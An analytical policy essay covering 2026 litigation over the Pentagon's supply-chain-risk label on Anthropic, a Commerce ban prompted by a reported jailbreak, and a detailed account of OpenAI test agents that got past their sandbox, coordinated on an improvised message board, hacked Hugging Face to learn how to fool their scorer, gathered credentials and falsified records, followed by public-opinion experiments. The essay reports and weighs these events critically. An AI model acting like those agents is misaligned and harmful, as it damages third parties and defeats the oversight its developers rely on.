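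The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the challenge under the 2018 law. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, its judges refused to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI in wartime.

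On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

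| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did its procedural errors matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September |

Both courts could be right about the definitions, because Congress worded the two laws differently. Their conclusions on retaliation are harder to reconcile, since the same officials acted in the same week. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, the most openly punitive measures.

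The judges in Washington disagreed mainly about the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A satellite company that openly refused to photograph hospitals for targeting might then qualify. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) emphasizes this danger, though CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

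On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, was that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because the court had reversed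 panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude.

### What people could take from the label

People who hear a software company called a "supply-chain risk to national security" will probably imagine spyware or a foreign owner. President Trump and Hegseth alleged neither when they announced the measures. Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" that was endangering troops, and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. Readers could learn from their posts what the dispute was about, but the official label suggested a technical fault. The government later admitted that it could not distinguish this fault from those of any other model.

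More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called deep fear, confusion and doubt, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days, but they did so on the president's orders, so this does not show that they thought Claude was dangerous. Investors seem to have been less worried by November, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion with the label still in force.

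Each side could sum up a ruling in a few words that left out its limits. The headline of Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) was true of only one designation, and the article mentioned only at the end that another was still before the court in Washington. After the September ruling, Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The judges had confirmed that the law allowed him to use the label, but they had not found that Claude contained a backdoor or that Anthropic had tampered with anything.

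### The executive order of 2 June

While the Pentagon defended the label, other parts of the government wanted earlier access to Anthropic's most capable models. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

On 2 June Trump signed "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", the executive order that gives the government a preview of models above a classified threshold. Participation is voluntary, but the government gets access before the "trusted partners" to whom companies give early access.

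The order applies the reasoning behind Project Glasswing to the government's own networks, such as those for air traffic control or the tax system. Keeping the threshold secret also prevents rivals from learning which abilities American agencies consider dangerous.

But a secret threshold also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the government applies the same standard to every company. The RUSI commentary by Hurel contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models and evaluate them, but under published rules. Hurel notes, however, that companies are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is also their regulator.

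### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. On 12 June it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain why the directive covered foreign employees in Anthropic's offices.

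Lutnick referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" but gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic judged that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

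Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. A company usually knows where a customer's card or internet connection is registered but rarely knows their citizenship, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The order was about foreigners, but Americans also lost access, including those using the models to repair software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told other developers to consider whether they also needed ways to check users' nationality.

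News headlines differed on what the government had ordered. *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* (2026) described a global shutdown in its headline, although the article said that the order covered foreigners and led to the shutdown. The headline of Padmanabhan (2026), *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access*, was accurate. The difference matters because ordering a global shutdown implies that the government thought the models too dangerous for anyone, while a ban on foreigners implies that they were valuable and might reach the wrong people.

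### Whether a jailbreak justified the ban

Anthropic distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which work only in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing, in which the US government had taken part. It also said that no company could rule out narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases if the rule applied to every company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the government's own tests lend it some support, because a common jailbreak sometimes worked even on the American models that the Commerce Department had praised after CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek.

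The government could answer that a small flaw in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. Anthropic had itself restricted Mythos Preview because of what such a model could do. Fable 5 made a related model available to the public, with safeguards. If officials heard, three days after the release, that those safeguards might fail, they had to decide before they could be sure. They could reverse a pause within weeks, but nobody could undo a theft of data or an attack on a hospital. They may also have known more than they told Anthropic, since intelligence agencies often cannot reveal how they learned something.

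This is a decent argument for a short pause, but it doesn't explain why the ban depended on nationality. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and a foreign spy can open an account under an American name. The operators Anthropic caught in 2025 had used a hidden network to reach Claude. Export law may have been the quickest power available to the Commerce Department. If so, the legal tool shaped the description of the danger.

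More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that June to object that the models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at hacking. If they were right, the ban did little to stop foreign attackers, who could use another model, and deprived defenders of a useful one.

Earlier tests mostly support the specialists. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched one of Mythos Preview's results, though Mythos still led in exploiting flaws. The description "not uniquely good" is therefore fair for most of the work that defenders and attackers do, but more doubtful for the hardest attacks. Anthropic said the reported jailbreak had produced nothing close to those attacks, and the government published no evidence to the contrary.

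The directive also blurred the difference between a model's abilities and its safeguards. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard has failed in some circumstances, without showing that the model has any new ability. Because Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, people could guess at it from whatever they had heard about Mythos, and Senator Warner's remark about classified systems soon suggested something far more alarming than a narrow jailbreak.

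### Allies and the return of access

Lutnick's directive, as Anthropic quoted it, made no exception for allies. On its face, it covered even the British staff of AISI, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. AISI was one of the few organizations outside the United States that had the skill and enough experience with the model to judge how serious the jailbreak was, and the British government shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Washington.

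European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month but, according to RUSI, did not discuss the directive. Afterwards Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. By then the White House and the company were working on a way to assess how serious a model's flaws are, which the government had lacked when it issued the order. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Pentagon's label stayed in place, and government lawyers were still defending it five months after Trump's statement.

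The effect on allies may last longer than the ban did. Hurel argues that foreign governments learned from it that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. She connects this with European plans for home-grown AI tools and with a British group, including the defence company BAE Systems, that intends to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The ban cannot have caused these projects, which take more than a few days to plan, but it gave their supporters a strong argument. She also expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If that trend continues, the ban will have helped Chinese companies find customers, although it was meant to protect an American advantage.

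### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Hurel sees three dangers in treating access to AI models as a national security matter: fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Fragmentation means that each company and government sets its own rules for who may use a model, often without publishing the criteria or offering an appeal. Security researchers in the companies' access programmes, for instance, do not always know what kind of access they have. Exclusion means that people outside the United States, and most people inside it, have no say in decisions that affect them. Capture means that a government gains control over a company's commercial choices, the reverse of the regulatory capture that LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking.

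She considers capture the most serious danger. Without a shared standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just designated a supply-chain risk would find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request for early access. Being a trusted partner of the government is also good for business. Shared rules would not remove the pressure, but a company could cite them when turning down a request.

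Anthropic's experience only partly supports her. The company kept its two limits despite the designation, sued the government and won one of its two cases, so it was hardly captured. But few companies could have paid for two lawsuits while expecting to lose billions of dollars in revenue. Smaller contractors, or competitors who saw what happened, may have accepted "all lawful uses" without arguing publicly, and there would be little evidence of such decisions.

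Her complaint about fragmentation is better supported. Within four months, the same government used a procurement law, an executive order and an export control on one company's models, with different officials in charge and different accounts of the danger. She also says that the attention to a few closed models distracts from ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, much as security practitioners had said about Mythos.

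### When "cybersecurity" replaces an argument

By autumn several members of Congress wanted to replace this improvised approach with a law, but they disagreed about who should have the power to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give it to the secretary of homeland security, while Senator John Kennedy would leave it to private actors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the Commerce Department and independent auditors oversee AI, and argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

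In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Mailyn Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) welcomed this activity but cautioned that "cybersecurity" could become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. Hardly anyone opposes cybersecurity, so invoking it can cut discussion short. Someone still has to decide how much help to attackers is too much, how to weigh it against the help to defenders, whether a user's nationality is a sensible test, and what evidence a company may see and dispute before it loses the right to sell its product.

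Anthropic also wanted a law. In its statement of 12 June, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a process, Lutnick would have had to explain what the jailbreak let users do that they could not already do with GPT-5.5.

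## Reports of AI agents escaping containment

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was behind the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet.

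In this incident, the sandbox failed, not the control over who could use the models. Journalists and politicians soon said that an AI had "escaped" or "gone rogue". On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators published long reports that let readers compare those words with what happened.

### The test and the attack

The ExploitGym test gives a model software with a specified flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which carry out long series of actions without step-by-step instructions, and intended each agent to work alone.

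Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks improvised a message board on one of OpenAI's internal services, used it to share what they found, and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws.

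Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and used an account at a company that OpenAI did not name. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

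Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part.

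An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the activity. Redwood Research attributed roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI wrote in its first statement that the models had looked for secret information to cheat on the test, which many people took to mean the answer key. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* later corrected Platformer's earlier reports of this, because the agents had worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting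 the ones they already had.

"Motive" here means the reasons the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully explain their behaviour. The investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the results suggest that the story about the answer key has some basis and is incomplete. In August, OpenAI still wrote that looking up solutions online was "a primary driver" of the incident.

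Agents also stated clearly in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few withdrew, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. These records contradict Fortune (2026), which had reported on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

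The investigation is the best public evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it has limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, which excluded the attack on its own systems, and it could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators said they had disclosed any important removals. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the records, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

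### Tests with the door left open

Anthropic disclosed three similar intrusions by Claude models in July, and Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. Misconfigured tests contributed to these incidents. For example, engineers might tell a model to attack a company on a simulated network but forget to disconnect the simulation from the internet. If a real company has the same name, the model might attack it without having broken out of containment.

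"Escape" is a poor word for a case in which a misconfigured test left the model uncontained. The distinction may not matter to the victim, but it affects what needs fixing. Preventing misconfigured tests requires better checks by engineers, while preventing a repeat of the OpenAI case also requires stronger sandboxes and models that stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

Other developers' models were also prone to cheating. Platformer cites an AISI study in which every model tried to cheat on cyber tests at least some of the time. Ethan Perez, who leads an Anthropic team that works to keep models to their developers' intentions, said the right response was to act "as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us".

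### "Escaped", "rogue" and "broke containment"

OpenAI titled its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* contrasts this with the BBC's headline, "OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack". OpenAI's title was accurate but did not indicate that its own models had attacked its partner. The BBC's headline at least identified the attacker, although it attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, which wrote in August that its models had "circumvented controls".

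Politicians and advocates described the incident in stronger terms. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, said that GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face". In Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan described OpenAI's most powerful model as "escaping containment". MacKenzie wrote in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that the models "broke out of containment". The Washington Examiner's headline, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, referred to a single model, although several hundred agents were involved.

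These words get the most important facts right. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents got past its restrictions. They entered real systems without the owners' permission, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Security engineers also commonly use "sandbox escape" for a program getting past its restrictions, and the term implies no motive. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes agents moving "beyond their sandbox environment".

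The records give little support for the idea that the agents wanted to be free, which is what "escape" usually implies outside that profession. The agents used the internet to look for ways to pass a test, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help other agents. A system trying to secure its own freedom or survival would hardly have done that.

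But the agents did go beyond their instructions. OpenAI had directed them to attack a practice target, not another company. It also found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, was therefore too reassuring when he described the incident in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it".

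"Escaped" can also suggest that a copy of the model is now at large. Neither report says that a model copied its weights to an outside computer. As far as the published record shows, the models kept running on OpenAI's machines and sent commands and programs elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, doubted that such copying had happened, but pointed out that the public evidence does not rule it out after 12 July, since agents later gained extensive access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could help settle the question by letting outsiders investigate that later period too.

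The press release from Lieu's office quotes a supporter of the bill as saying that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to "copy themselves onto outside servers". His remark appears below an account of the attack on Hugging Face, so readers could easily have thought he was describing that attack, but he was talking about other tests.

Some writers defend describing AI agents in human terms. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, argues that too little of this leads to bad predictions, just as too much does. That standard is sensible, and some human comparisons meet it better than others. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, compared the agents to a student taking a test. The agents behave much more like a student desperate to cheat than like a prisoner who wants to get out.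 Even so, Shea-Blymyer said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a hacking operation.

The most serious argument for alarming language comes from Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators. She wrote in a personal post, quoted by Platformer, that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She based this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their efforts to falsify records of their actions. She argued that another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company and draw later models into it. She thought frontier agents would probably be able to do this within six months.

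Her percentage is a judgment, since nobody knows how long the path to a takeover is. Her argument does not depend on agents wanting freedom, because agents that only pursue a higher score could also benefit from hiding from their developers and controlling more computers. Finding the word "rogue" silly is therefore not a reason to dismiss the danger.

Words such as "escaped" also draw attention away from the people in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing the same, but those on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within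 days.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. If the results are roughly right, ordinary precautions would have made the attack much less likely. The US government's October guidance uses the term "control incident", which fits the attack well and is more neutral than "rogue", but is unlikely to replace it in headlines.

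### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The attack gave them a vivid reason to act, but they had probably started work on the bill before then, since it contains detailed thresholds and procedures, and in June Moran had proposed a law on reporting AI incidents.

Under the bill, developers of the largest commercial models would have to keep the ability to slow down, restrict or shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it in an emergency. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own and would have to start with milder measures where these were enough. The government could act if a system sabotaged a shutdown order, hid its actions from monitoring, gained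 unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

Lieu's office said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the attack on Hugging Face and by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the bill would probably not have applied to the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to outside users, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in such a test, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use. Lawyers could argue that breaking into a real company is no longer part of a test, but the bill would still not cover that model.

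An off switch would not have helped much. OpenAI was able to stop its agents and did so once it understood what they were doing, but it did not notice until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out. By then most of the agents involved had stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Faster detection, or a duty to report the warning signs in May and June, would have been more useful.

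The bill makes more sense as a precaution for models that millions of people use. If similar agents misbehaved while running inside banks or hospitals, the developer might hesitate to shut down a profitable service, and clear legal authority could save time. Thierer doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also worries that companies would do only what the law required, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. That second objection applies to almost any safety rule. His doubt about speed is harder to answer, because the agents went from their first success against Hugging Face to control of a server within about a day.

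The campaign for the bill also revived an older claim. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps people call their representatives, says that Anthropic's most powerful model "broke into nearly all of the agency's classified systems" during an authorised test. Unlike many of the viral posts in June, the page mentions the authorisation, but it presents the break-in as established and cites it, along with the attack on Hugging Face, as an example of AI "slipping out of human control". If the NSA asked for the test, the model was doing what people had told it to do.

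### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Before the August reports, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Platformer reported that investors complained the leading companies were trying to capture the regulators or hurt open-source developers. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost.

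On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, Trump presented it as a way for the industry to police itself. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord at least addresses a weakness that the attack exposed, because an independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records in June might have asked why the tests were continuing. Its value depends on how much the auditors may see and whether they may publish it.

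Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte had warned against this kind of arrangement, in which an intelligence chief has a leading role in AI policy. An intelligence chief can see classified evidence of foreign attacks, but the warning signs at OpenAI were in the company's own logs, and its staff had already seen some of them.

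In November, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, described fears of cyberattacks and outages alongside fears of AI agents going rogue. Clayton said officials had investigated the disruptions and found no link between them. Giella cites no evidence that AI agents caused any of them, but a reader who had heard about escaped AI all summer might easily suspect it.

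The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and on 18 November the House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress began in January, but on 26 November it was still in committee. Trump had said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Obernolte and Trahan's rival oversight bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding certain duties of their own, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Four months after the attack, Congress had passed neither bill.

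### Planning for "the day after"

In October, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they expected it within 6 to 12 months. They were also "racing to educate members of Congress".

Sean Lawson, who has written a book on cyber-doom rhetoric in the United States, finds this familiar. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) describes a pattern that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. Experts treat a disaster as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that the US government will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. Journalists then treat the experts' worry as evidence of the threat.

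The phrase "the day after" comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the early 1990s the research organisation RAND turned it into a method for planning exercises, including several about cyberattacks. A 1996 RAND study described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He lists later exercises and films such as Cyber ShockWave, Cybergeddon and American Blackout.

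He accepts that planning for emergencies is useful, but objects that such exercises can also work as marketing, much as critics had said of OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. Here the audience is Congress, and a company that persuades legislators to expect a catastrophe also gains influence over what they do about it.

*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) had made a related argument a month earlier, near the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House Intelligence Committee had just published a review that approvingly quoted the scholar Ben Buchanan, who compared the challenge of AI to the "failure of imagination" before those attacks. Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, drew the same comparison in The New York Times. Lawson replies that officials in the 1990s had imagined too much. They worried about terrorists with computers and biological weapons, but the hijackers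 used neither. He cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to use biological weapons, and warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" that date from 1991.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when a disaster will happen. It is weaker evidence that fear of new technology caused the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks. A government can study several threats at once, so Lawson would have to show that work on the exotic ones took people or money away from the search for Al Qaeda. One of his examples, the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, also fits his argument badly, because NSA staff broke into real Pentagon networks, which made it a red-team test as well as a scenario about the future.

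The obvious reply to Lawson is that the incidents of 2026 were real, unlike the attack RAND's players imagined, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its defences afterwards. The investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning, and OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside team agree on the main events. The disclosure is also hard to explain as marketing, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police and OpenAI had to admit that it had missed its own warning signs.

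But the attack supports only part of what the companies now predict. It showed that AI agents can break into a real company without human direction, which nobody could show in the 1990s. It did not cut off anyone's money, electricity or water, and Hugging Face's staff detected the agents and shut them out with the help of open-source AI models. A national emergency would require attacks on better-protected systems, lasting damage, and failures by the people who would repair it. All three are possible, and a hostile government or criminal group could pursue them deliberately, which OpenAI's agents did not do.

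Lawson's list of failed predictions is a reason to ask for evidence at each of those steps, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence for the first. The companies' forecast can be checked because it has a deadline. If no such catastrophe has happened by October 2027, the forecast will belong on Lawson's list, though the year's work on repairing software and tightening sandboxes may have helped prevent one.

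## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Ordinary polls cannot show whether security language changes public opinion, as officials, companies and journalists often expect it to. Polls record what people say when asked, and people may have held those views for years. To test a message's effect, researchers have to show it to randomly chosen people, show others a different message or none, and compare the answers. Few have run such experiments with messages about AI and national security, although many pollsters have asked about the subject.

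### Three messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one such experiment for GovAI, a research group then at the University of Oxford, as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* presents the results. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups each read an additional message:

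- The nationalist message argued for more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risk message warned of accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons, and quoted Elon Musk's claim that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message repeated the warning about accidents but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and hoped that researchers could use it for good.

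All four groups then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Message | Agreed with more military AI | Disagreed with more military AI | Average score for military AI | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
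| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% |

GovAI reported that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and that the other messages had little effect. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, according to the answers in GovAI's *Appendix B*, though a reader could easily mistake the 27% for a drop in percentage points.

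The 27% matches the fall in the average score. Strong agreement counted as 2, mild agreement as 1, a neutral answer as 0, and disagreement as −1 or −2. According to GovAI (2019), people who answered "don't know" received the overall average. The control group scored 0.614 on this scale and the war-risk group 0.446, which is 27% lower. That percentage depends on placing zero at the neutral answer. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5%. On either numbering, the warning moved the average answer by about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale.

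Even this small effect could be partly due to chance. The three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% standard would still show at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. The common-humanity message also contained the paragraph about accidents but changed almost nothing, which is another reason for caution. Perhaps Musk's remark about a world war caused the difference, or Hawking's hopeful words offset the warning.

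The nationalist message was the closest of the three to threat logic, but it did not increase support for military AI. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured what a further argument adds to the race frame, not the effect of the frame itself. One paragraph also can't reproduce years of exposure to speeches and headlines.

Zhang and Dafoe also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between support for more military AI and support for cooperation with China. The public apparently did not see these policies as alternatives, although many politicians present them that way.

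### Warnings about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as biased software. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits.

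Catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, which remained much the greater concern. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that a focus on catastrophe could still distract institutions from current harms, because they have limited money and staff. Britain's AI institute, for example, dropped bias from its remit when it concentrated on security.

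Being worried is also different from being willing to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages could mobilise people, using a sample of 1,063. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The four researchers work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations and want the public to demand regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result.

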